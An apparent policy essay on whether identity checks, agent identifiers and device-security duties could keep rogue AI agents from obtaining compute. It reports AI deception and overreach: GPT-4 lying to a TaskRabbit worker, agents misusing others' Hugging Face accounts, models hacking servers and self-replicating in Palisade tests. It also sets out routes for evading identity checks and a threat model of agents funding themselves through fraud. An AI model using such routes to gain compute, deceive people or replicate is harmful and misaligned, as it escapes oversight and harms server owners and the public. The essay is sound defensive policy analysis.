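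### What a cloud company would have to ask

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies, which rent out processing power over the internet, to identify anyone who uses enough of it to train a leading AI model. The paper suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million.

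Cloud companies already record the hours each customer uses each chip for billing. They can convert those hours into total calculations without reading the customer's data. Under the proposal, a company would watch for customers passing 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any that reached the threshold without passing the identity check. To pass the check, a customer would have to show proof of incorporation, name its directors and everyone who owns at least a quarter of it, and say roughly what the compute was for.

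Egan and Heim say in a footnote that a rogue model might behave like a computer worm and seek more compute to copy itself onto, so providers should make sure that their customers are legitimate legal entities. But the scheme covers only the compute used to train models, and an agent with a downloaded model needs compute only to run it.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule, with no minimum size, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Every American cloud provider would have to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers only, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

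A provider that checks only foreigners must either believe anyone who claims to be American or demand proof from all its American customers. If it requires no proof, a foreign criminal or an AI agent will claim to be American. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the Washington digital-rights group CDT, predicted that providers would have to demand documents from Americans. It also objected that providers would have to keep foreign customers' details for long periods and give some of those details to the government without a court order.

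Some commenters on an earlier outline of the rule thought it would be ineffective because malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. Most commenters wanted the department to weigh the costs against the benefits, but it could estimate only the costs. Its estimates ranged from about $270,000 to $172 million a year, partly because it did not know whether the rule would cover 25 companies or 1,837.

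The department expected each check to take 20 minutes of a manager's time, worth about $39. As a rough test, suppose that one new customer in 1,000 is an attacker who would do $1 million of harm. The checks then break even if they prevent 3.9% of that harm. If only one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, they have to prevent 39%. Neither figure includes the customers' own time or the cost of setting up and updating the system, which makes up about 44% of the department's high estimate.

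The Commerce Department has apparently never finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after the consultation closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's provisions on AI training.

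### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department then turned instead to its controls on chip exports. Companies based in China could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that amount equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

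Under the rule, suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a refusal to answer is a warning sign, and on WilmerHale's reading, the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation. A data centre therefore cannot avoid the control by staying silent. Suppliers may also need to find out about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

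The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale doubts that the department has the power to impose every part of it, because the department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export controls, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have given it clearer authority.

Even if the rule survives, it will do little about rogue agents, because it depends on where a customer is headquartered and doesn't cover small amounts of compute. The next table applies each scheme to an agent that wants to rent 20 servers with eight chips each.

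| Scheme | Whom the provider must check | Likely effect on the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egan and Heim's proposal (2023) | Customers using enough compute to train a leading model | None, because it uses too little |
| Commerce Department's proposal (2024) | All customers give details, and foreign ones must prove their identity | It needs a convincing identity, or has to pass as American |
| Export rule (November 2026) | Companies from China and other listed countries using the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips | None, because it uses too little |

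### Can cloud companies stop an agent from paying?

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it would be to cut off a rogue agent that has money. Some expect it to be fairly easy. They accept that stopping agents from stealing money would be hard, but think governments could stop them from spending it on compute. An agent also becomes easier to detect as it makes more copies of itself.

Others reply that blocking payment would require policing everyone who buys or rents an eight-chip server. One participant in the debate reported renting three such servers without an identity check.

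The size of the order would not expose the agent. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 16 servers, and perhaps 20 to leave room for its working data. Twenty servers have 160 chips, about a fifth of the threshold in the November rule. A model with one trillion parameters fits on two servers, an amount that universities and start-ups routinely rent.

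A determined agent could also hire people to act for it, hide behind a company with a respectable name, or go to a country with looser rules. But the researchers who make this case think the world could keep rogue agents from getting most chips, and that the agents' position would get worse as governments took more care over new chips. They don't claim that such agents would match a large legitimate company.

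The two sides therefore disagree less about how big such agents could grow than about whether anyone could eliminate them. If the harm depends on how many copies are running, limiting an agent to a few hundred chips could prevent most of it, and q would be high even though the agent survived. But q would be low if a handful of copies can do the worst damage. Which case applies depends on what the agent is trying to do, since running a million scams takes a lot of compute and one well-planned intrusion may take very little.

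*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues against customer checks across the AI industry. Cato fears that companies would avoid security work if it brought them extra scrutiny, leaving fewer people studying how to defend networks. It wants governments to try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices first. Trying those first makes sense for human criminals, but heavier penalties would not deter an AI agent that has no owner.

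### Shops and smugglers

Identity checks on cloud customers also miss people who buy their own chips. Anyone can buy a gaming graphics card in a shop and use it to run many of the smaller open-weight models. Extending the checks to these sales would affect millions of gamers. An AI agent cannot collect a parcel or plug in a card, though, so it would need a human helper, whom the police could identify and prosecute.

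Chip smuggling shows how much determined buyers can get past an existing control. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for 875 agents with 160 chips each. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments, and the estimate is now two years old.

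The controls on advanced chips seem to have had some effect despite the smuggling, so these figures only partly support the asymmetry argument. Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money and that the chip embargo held it back.

The smugglers also had advantages that a rogue agent would lack, including staff, warehouses and customers who could wait for delivery. An agent could buy from them, but it would have to pay their prices and trust them to deliver.

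### The record of customer checks in banking

Banks have checked their customers for decades, with discouraging results. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. Other estimates are higher but still low. Europol, for example, calculated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

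Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $274 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including about $41 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and has an interest in showing that compliance is expensive. Even half that amount would be a high cost for the little money intercepted.

However, Pol's measure counts the money that authorities take from criminals, while q is the share of harm that a control prevents, and the two can differ widely. A fraudster who gives up because no bank will open an account leaves nothing to confiscate, and a bank record can help convict a murderer without leading to any confiscation.

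The controls also make crime less profitable. In an invented example, a trafficker earns $10 million and expects to lose 0.1% of it, or $10,000, to confiscation. If he also has to pay a launderer 10% to hide the money, he loses another $1 million, which Pol's measure leaves out. The fee goes to another criminal, but it still makes trafficking less attractive. Pol's figure does show that taking a customer's details is very different from stopping the customer, but it cannot settle whether the controls are worth their cost, because nobody has a good estimate of how much crime they prevent by reducing profits.

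Two episodes in the American history of these rules are relevant to compute. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the first reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress has since made a crime.

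A customer could split an order for compute between several cloud companies in the same way. This is difficult when training a large model, which requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, but an agent running many separate copies of itself could easily run each one on a different provider. Egan and Heim would let cloud companies share information to detect split orders, though American competition law may restrict what they can share.

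Cloud checks could still work better than banking checks in one respect. The Commerce Department estimates that four large companies dominate the cloud market, so a regulator could cover most of it without supervising thousands of small firms, although a rogue agent would look for one of those small firms.

### Can an AI system pass the check?

The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks based on what an agent would need to do to copy itself and keep running. The tasks fell into 20 families, some of which involved identity checks. A model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 families, and in nine when only the hardest tasks in each family counted.

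In early 2025, the models could already rent a cloud server, but identity checks were among their weak points. In December 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The 60% covers many skills in simplified settings, so it doesn't show how often a current model would get past a real cloud company's checks. Still, the increase makes the old result from early 2025 a poor basis for a policy meant to last ten years.

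An agent may not need to pass the check itself. When testers gave GPT-4 access to a human worker through the hiring site TaskRabbit in 2023, the model claimed to have a vision impairment and got the worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots. In the UK institute's more recent tests, described earlier, an agent invented fake identities to win over the maintainer of a software project. An agent that steals a customer's password also benefits from any checks that customer passed, as OpenAI's agents did with other people's Hugging Face accounts.

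### Why websites can't pick out the bots

Websites have tried to distinguish people from programs for more than 20 years, mostly with CAPTCHAs. These are puzzles, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photos of buses, that were meant to be easier for people than for computers.

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of bots described in earlier research.

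| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA photos | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha photos | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The bots matched or beat people on accuracy in every row and were much faster at reading text. The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers had built each bot for one type of puzzle and sometimes tested it on an older version. Still, it is a good small example of the asymmetry argument, because by 2023 honest visitors were losing time to these puzzles and up to half were failing them, while a well-equipped attacker got through.

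Since then, evasion has become easier still. An ordinary AI agent that can see a screen and move a cursor no longer needs a special solver, and in July 2025 a user showed ChatGPT's agent ticking a box to confirm that it was human. Websites now rely more on signals such as a visitor's device, network address and past behaviour. These can work well against crude bots, but they also make people look suspicious if they use privacy tools or share a connection with thousands of others.

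### How an agent can identify itself

A website could instead ask honest agents to say what they are. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Each identifier would link to information others need to deal with the system safely, such as whether it has a safety certificate, whom to investigate if it causes an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down.

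A program can put any name it likes on a request to a website, so the identifier also needs to be hard to forge. A standard called Web Bot Auth, in development since 2025, does this with digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at its own web address.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request, adding the time and the address of the published key.
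3. The website fetches the published key and checks that it fits the signature. A program that merely calls itself ChatGPT fails the check because it doesn't have OpenAI's secret key.

OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025. Amazon added signatures to its tool for browsing agents the same year, and Visa announced a scheme for shopping agents that uses the same technique.

The signature proves only that the sender holds the key. Anyone, including a rogue agent, can create a pair of keys, so a website still has to decide whose keys to trust. An agent can also get hold of a trusted key, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

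Even a genuine signature does not show what an agent is allowed to do. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* argues that identity systems now have to show who authorised an agent, what it may do and when a human must step in. Existing systems do this badly because an agent can inherit its user's login, and with it all the user's permissions. If an agent emptied a bank account, a signature would show that the agent came from a well-known company, but not whether the account holder had asked for this.

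### A register compared with refusal by default

A government could require every AI agent to carry an identifier and fine operators who don't comply. This would bind companies with a reputation and money to lose, but criminals would ignore it, and an agent without an owner would have nobody to register it. The asymmetry argument is correct about this kind of rule, because the register would list the agents whose operators were willing to sign up, and those agents are the least likely to be dangerous.

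An identifier rule can constrain even agents that don't follow it if websites, banks and cloud companies refuse any agent without an accepted identifier. An agent without one can't open an account, even if it has no information about the rule. This form of denial, like gun licensing, works through suppliers who obey the law.

| Rule | Agent with a law-abiding operator | Agent with a criminal operator | Ownerless agent |
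| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register with fines | Signs up | Stays off the register | Stays off the register |
| Refusal by default | Gets in with its identifier | Needs a false or stolen identifier, or a lenient supplier | Needs a false or stolen identifier, or a lenient supplier |

Because CAPTCHAs fail to keep out AI agents, an agent can pretend to be a person on a website that turns away unidentified agents but admits unidentified people. Something like this may already have happened. The internet company Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that when websites blocked the declared crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, Perplexity fetched their pages by posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this and said that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic. To prevent such impersonation, a website would have to ask people for credentials as well.

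People without credentials would then bear much of the burden. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many others have a document but no recent phone to scan it with, or have good reasons not to tell a website who they are. Small operators, such as a student who writes her own agent or a volunteer group that archives web pages, would also need approval from whoever keeps the list of trusted keys. Large AI companies would get approval easily, and the keeper of the list would gain power over their new competitors.

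Whether a website should refuse visitors without an accepted credential depends on what the site protects. Suppose 100,000 people visit each day, 3% of them have no credential the site accepts, and each of those loses $1 by being turned away. Refusal costs them $3,000 a day. That is worthwhile if it stops ten agents a day from each taking $1,000 from a bank's customers, since it prevents $10,000 of harm, but not if it only stops them from copying recipes. Banks and cloud companies therefore have a good case for refusing unidentified customers, and most other websites have a weak one.

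Less strict checks would be less burdensome. A bank could let an unidentified customer hold a small balance and ask for proof of identity only before large transfers. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that a trusted body confirm once that someone is a real person, who could then prove this to websites without giving a name. This would protect privacy, but people could still sell or lend their credentials to an AI agent.

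The benefit also depends on how many suppliers refuse unidentified customers. A bank that turns away unidentified agents protects its own customers whatever other banks do. But an agent seeking compute can use any supplier, so checks at 99 cloud companies achieve much less if the hundredth has none. The agent would probably pay more there, and investigators would know where to look. Governments can also pressure countries that harbour such suppliers. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

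Refusing customers who fail an identity check does not stop an agent that breaks in. The Spanish data protection agency recently received its first report of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, which looked for vulnerabilities until it could log in and then altered personal data. An agent can get compute the same way. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that rogue agents would try to take over small cloud companies with weak security.

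### Identity checks and the four questions

Identity checks are easy to evade at present, because an agent with money can find a supplier that asks for little more than a means of payment. Consistent checks across suppliers would force the agent to use a false identity, a human accomplice or a stolen account. Each of these adds delay and a risk of exposure, though using a false identity gets easier as models improve. Checks would most limit an agent that needs thousands of chips, since each extra account adds to the risk of getting caught.

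*Leakage* works differently for chips and for identities. A smuggled chip can be in only one place at a time. A cloud company can switch off a rented chip at any moment, which Egan and Heim consider a major advantage over controlling sales. A stolen password or signing key can be copied like an unlocked film, so any number of agents can use it until the owner cancels it.

*Compliant actors* cause some of the harm, and identifiers could help in those cases even if rule-breakers never used them. After the Hugging Face break-in, a signature on the agents' traffic could have shortened the search for their operator and let the company ask the operator to stop them. But agents that have escaped from a test won't sign their own requests, so the operator's network would have to add the signature to all outgoing traffic.

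Identity checks have mixed effects on defenders. A cloud company that knows its customers can warn them and help the police. But security researchers often scan websites without announcing themselves, and people who investigate criminal forums can't do so under their own names. The identity documents that companies collect can also be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of government identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age. Requiring identification on every website would create thousands of such collections, while requiring it only at banks and for large purchases of compute would add few, since most banks and compute sellers already know who their customers are.

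## Stolen computing power

An agent that can't pass an identity check may still be able to run on someone else's computer. Thieves already take computing power in three ways:

- *Hijacked machines.* A thief breaks into a server, office computer or home device and runs software on it, most often a program that mines cryptocurrency.
- *Stolen cloud credentials.* A thief uses a company's password or access key to rent machines or send requests to hosted models, and the company gets the bill.
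- *Exposed AI services.* Someone runs a model on their own server and leaves it open to the internet, so strangers can use it at the owner's expense.

Stealing access to AI models is often called "LLMjacking", after "large language model". The provider of a hosted model can cut off a thief, but if the thief runs a downloaded model on a hijacked server, only the server's owner and the companies that host it or connect it to the internet can do so.

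### The market in stolen access

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes cases that Google's security investigators handled that year, with bills of up to $1 million. A reseller called Jet Night offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

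Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. Like the illegal gun trade, it gets its supply from lawful owners, but these owners can disable what was stolen.

Cloud companies can also act before the victim notices. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a thief who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limit slowed the theft.

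A default spending cap would help too. The Hacker News (2026) relays a Reddit user's claim that charges on a stolen Google key reached $82,314 in two days, when the usual bill was $180 a month. If the charges built up evenly, a cap of $1,800 would have stopped the thief after about an hour.

Caps would also cut off an honest start-up whose product suddenly became popular, and they can fail if the thief gains an administrator's powers. In several of Google's cases, the victim had switched off its AI services and the thieves switched them on. A cloud company would therefore have to confirm any increase in the cap through a channel that the thief did not control.

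### An attack agent built to use other people's models

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the operators of an attack agent sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a model to carry them out. The instructions were to find targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

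The agent also had tools for finding more leaked keys and open services. Symantec thought its operators had designed it to sustain itself, with each break-in "capable of funding the next", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were probes or attempts to use stolen keys, so we can learn little about this agent from the total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the honeypot never ran the attackers' tools, and according to TechRadar, Symantec does not say how many victims the agent compromised. Criminals have clearly built such an agent, but nobody has published evidence of how well it works. Its human operators wanted it to do all this, so it was not a rogue AI agent in the sense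 used here, and police could arrest those operators.

Other attackers have also run hacking tools on exposed models. On 20 March, according to Zenity Labs, someone sent an exposed model the instructions for Strix, an agent that tests websites for security flaws, and aimed it at a third party's live site. In June, Sysdig saw another automated hacking tool use an exposed model.

They have many exposed services to choose from. Sysdig cites researchers who found about 175,000 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, in more than 130 countries. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute attributes the exposure to "haphazard deployment" in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026). Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise adds that companies leave models open so employees can reach them easily, and probably don't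 know that attackers can find them. Sometimes the software is partly to blame. Zenity Labs found that LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, accepts connections from the whole internet by default when installed on a public server.

### Can an agent install itself on a stolen server?

An agent that depends on someone's exposed model stops working when the owner closes the service. An agent that copies its own model onto other servers is harder to stop because each copy can run independently. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether current models can copy themselves this way.

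Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each agent to break into a server with a deliberate security flaw and install a working copy of a model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The hosted models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed an open-weight model instead of copying themselves.

| Agent | Model it had to install | Successes, leaving out runs in which the agent refused |
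| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |

The success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The rates for the smaller models are less certain. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

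Success rates that exclude refusals are a better guide to the danger, because a criminal can remove an open-weight model's guardrails. These rates do make the models look more dangerous than they are as released. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in only 7% of all attempts.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. A single demonstration doesn't show how often a whole chain would succeed.

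The targets were much easier to break into than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw, lacked a firewall and intrusion detection, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough would probably be the hardest part for an agent on the open internet.

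The installation was more realistic, and it will be hard to spot. Companies that work with AI routinely move files as large as the 119 GB model, though such a transfer would stand out at a dental office. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median organisation in a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant took ten days to detect an intruder.

### What a stolen machine can run

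A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in fast memory. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 13.5 GB if compressed to half a byte each, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Leading open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 500 GB even at half a byte each.

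| Stolen machine | Typical memory | What it could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home router or security camera | Less than 1 GB | No capable agent |
| Office laptop | 8–16 GB, shared with other programs | A small model, slowly |
| Gaming computer with a top graphics card | 32 GB on the card | A compressed 27-billion-parameter model |
| Server with one A100 chip | 80 GB on the chip | The same model uncompressed |
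| Server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB across the chips | A compressed trillion-parameter model |

Criminals have hijacked huge numbers of routers and cameras. An agent could in principle run a model on such devices by splitting it into parts and giving each device one part. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the devices would have to work in sequence, each waiting for the result from the one before.

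Suppose each router can spare 50 MB. The compressed 27-billion-parameter model needs 13,500 MB, or 270 routers. If it takes 40 milliseconds to send a result from one router to the next, each token takes almost 11 seconds, even if the calculations take no time. An agent that has to write 10,000 tokens to finish a task would need 30 hours. The routers also have to stay online together. If each is available 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 270 are available only about 7% of the time. The agent could keep spare routers for each part of the model, but it would then need many more routers.

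Better machines are easier to combine, because each can hold a larger part of the model. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, ran a model with 176 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards in different places, at roughly one token per second. That is slow for an agent that has to read long files and write code, but still of some use.

An agent could also use hijacked routers for simpler jobs, such as hiding where its traffic comes from. But to run more copies of a capable model, it needs gaming computers or servers with AI chips. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable chips, though the share is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

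### Owners control the thief's supply

A thief will ignore any rule about computer security, but a computer's owner usually obeys the law and would probably set a password or install an update if required to. As with gun-storage laws, each computer an owner secures is one fewer for a thief to hijack.

The harm such a duty prevents depends on how many machines the adversary needs. Suppose 2% of the 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, or 3,500, could run a capable model, and a new duty leads owners to secure four-fifths of them. An agent that needs one server has to search five times as long but will probably find one of the remaining 700, while an agent that wants to run 2,000 copies of itself will not find enough. Like identity checks, security duties therefore limit the size of the problem better than they prevent a single intrusion.

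A company that has just received a $1 million bill for stolen computing power doesn't need a law to make it protect its keys. The owner of an infected camera has much less reason to act, because the camera still works while attackers use it against other people. A legal duty adds most where the harm falls on someone other than the owner. A server that hosts a rogue agent is probably between these two cases, since its owner loses computing power but may not notice for weeks.

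### Quarantining infected customers

Mirai is malware that takes over routers, cameras and other internet-connected devices. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider to find out how to get its customers to remove it. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for two weeks.

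Quarantine left customers with access to little of the internet beyond 41 approved websites, and showed them a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could end the quarantine by filling in a form to say what they had done to remove the infection.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
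| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email made no measurable difference. In later interviews, only half the recipients remembered it. Quarantine worked, even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About 30% of them ran a virus scanner, which can't clean a camera, but many also unplugged the infected device.

Quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%, because 74% of customers who weren't told about Mirai also got rid of it. The malware disappears when a device restarts, and many people switch their devices off. Quarantine therefore cleaned about 18 more connections in every 100 within two weeks. If each quarantine cost the customer and provider $30 in lost time and phone calls, each extra clean connection would cost about $167. That would be worth paying to stop a device that took part in serious attacks, but not one that did almost nothing.

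The researchers could not explain why so few customers' devices were reinfected with Mirai. In their laboratory, most vulnerable devices were reinfected within an hour of restarting. But of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had another infection in the next five months. Customers may have changed their router settings or left the device unplugged, but most of those who had received no notice were not reinfected either.

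Quarantine harmed some customers. Of the 97 quarantined before the trial, 18 told the provider that they could not work, and some of those interviewed later said that their small businesses had lost money. Quarantine helps only if the provider knows about the infection, and the reports this provider relied on listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' best sensor detected each day.

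Mirai-infected cameras have too little computing power to run a capable agent, so the trial can't show how many rogue agents a similar policy would stop. But it is good evidence that pressure on owners can reduce the number of machines a criminal controls, and that a warning alone may achieve nothing. Malware that survives a restart, or an agent that resists removal, would probably be harder to clear.

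### Laws on device security

Another approach is to make devices harder to hijack before anyone buys them. Since April 2024, Britain's product security regime has banned makers of consumer smart devices from giving every unit the same default password, the weakness Mirai first exploited. Makers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and tell buyers how long they will provide security updates, though they can choose the length of that period.

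The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must handle security flaws for the time people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Most of the act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026.

When the European Commission proposed the act in 2022, it estimated that companies would spend up to €29 billion on compliance, and that the act would reduce the cost of security incidents to companies by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, so its estimate of the benefits may be optimistic. But even if companies spent €29 billion every year, the act would need to deliver only about a sixth of the lower estimate to break even. Compliance would cost small manufacturers more relative to their sales,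 and some cheap devices might disappear from the market.

These laws fit cameras better than the machines a capable AI agent would target. The British regime covers only consumer products, which excludes data-centre servers, and it exempts most laptops and desktop computers, including gaming computers. The European act covers far more, but it largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which includes some of the programs people use to run AI models. Both laws regulate sellers, so neither requires the owner of an AI server to set a password or install the manufacturer's updates.

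Some organisations do have such duties. Sophos (2026) reports that on 10 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for repairing the highest-risk flaws to three days. The directive applies to federal civilian agencies, which have staff to do the work. A small hospital would find the deadline much harder to meet, and a rushed update can disable equipment that patients depend on. A narrower duty would make more sense for private owners of powerful servers. It would require them to keep AI services off the open internet unless those services require a login, and to respond when a hosting company reports an intruder.

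Machines abroad are the biggest gap in any national law. If a country with a tenth of the world's exposed servers secured all of its own, the other nine-tenths would still be available to an agent anywhere. Rules on products can have a wider effect, because a manufacturer that fixes a router for Europe may sell the same version elsewhere.

Abandoned machines are also hard to secure, since nobody installs updates on them and the company that made their software may have closed. But an internet provider can disconnect a forgotten server without the owner's help. Providers have little reason to do this voluntarily. In the Mirai trial, about half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, and the provider had to pay staff to answer them. Çetin and colleagues therefore expected quarantine to be hard to expand. A government that wanted providers to do more would have to require it or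 help pay for it.

### How stolen computing power answers the four questions

A thief who needs only one machine or one stolen key can easily evade controls, because some owner will always be careless. Keeping a large number of stolen machines running is harder. Few machines can run a capable model, other criminals want them too, and the thief has to replace each one when its owner regains control.

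All stolen computing power comes from lawful owners, so duties on those owners can work. A hijacked server, like a smuggled chip, can serve only so many users at once, and owners can cancel stolen access keys.

Careless owners do not usually do the harm themselves, so most of the benefit of securing their machines counts under q. Securing the machines also helps owners avoid stolen data and surprise bills, which reduces the net cost of complying.

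Security duties generally make defenders stronger, unlike weakened encryption or guardrails that block incident responders, so D is probably small. The main dangers are that a quarantine cuts off someone who urgently needs the connection, or that a deadline forces a hospital to install an update before testing it. A phone line that customers can call at night and exceptions for critical equipment would reduce both dangers, though they would slow the response somewhat. Researchers also need legal permission to run honeypots and scan for exposed servers, because providers can't warn owners about machines that nobody has found.

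## Agents with no owner

An ownerless agent has no operator who could stop it or be arrested, whereas every incident described so far had a person or an organisation behind it. OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and police could arrest the people who ran the attack agent that Symantec's decoy recorded.

In 2023 METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, proposed testing AI agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to get resources, copy themselves and cope with new challenges in the wild. Agents could pass the test without stealing their own parameters or escaping from their developer, as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) explains. In 2024 three METR researchers, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, described in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*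 how a population of such agents might arise.

### How a population could start and spread

METR's scenario begins when a developer loses control of a capable model's parameters. Thieves might steal them, the developer might publish them, or an agent might copy them out. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few.

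The agents then need money. METR's researchers looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment. They estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 an hour per chip, $200 million would rent about 11,400 chips for a year.

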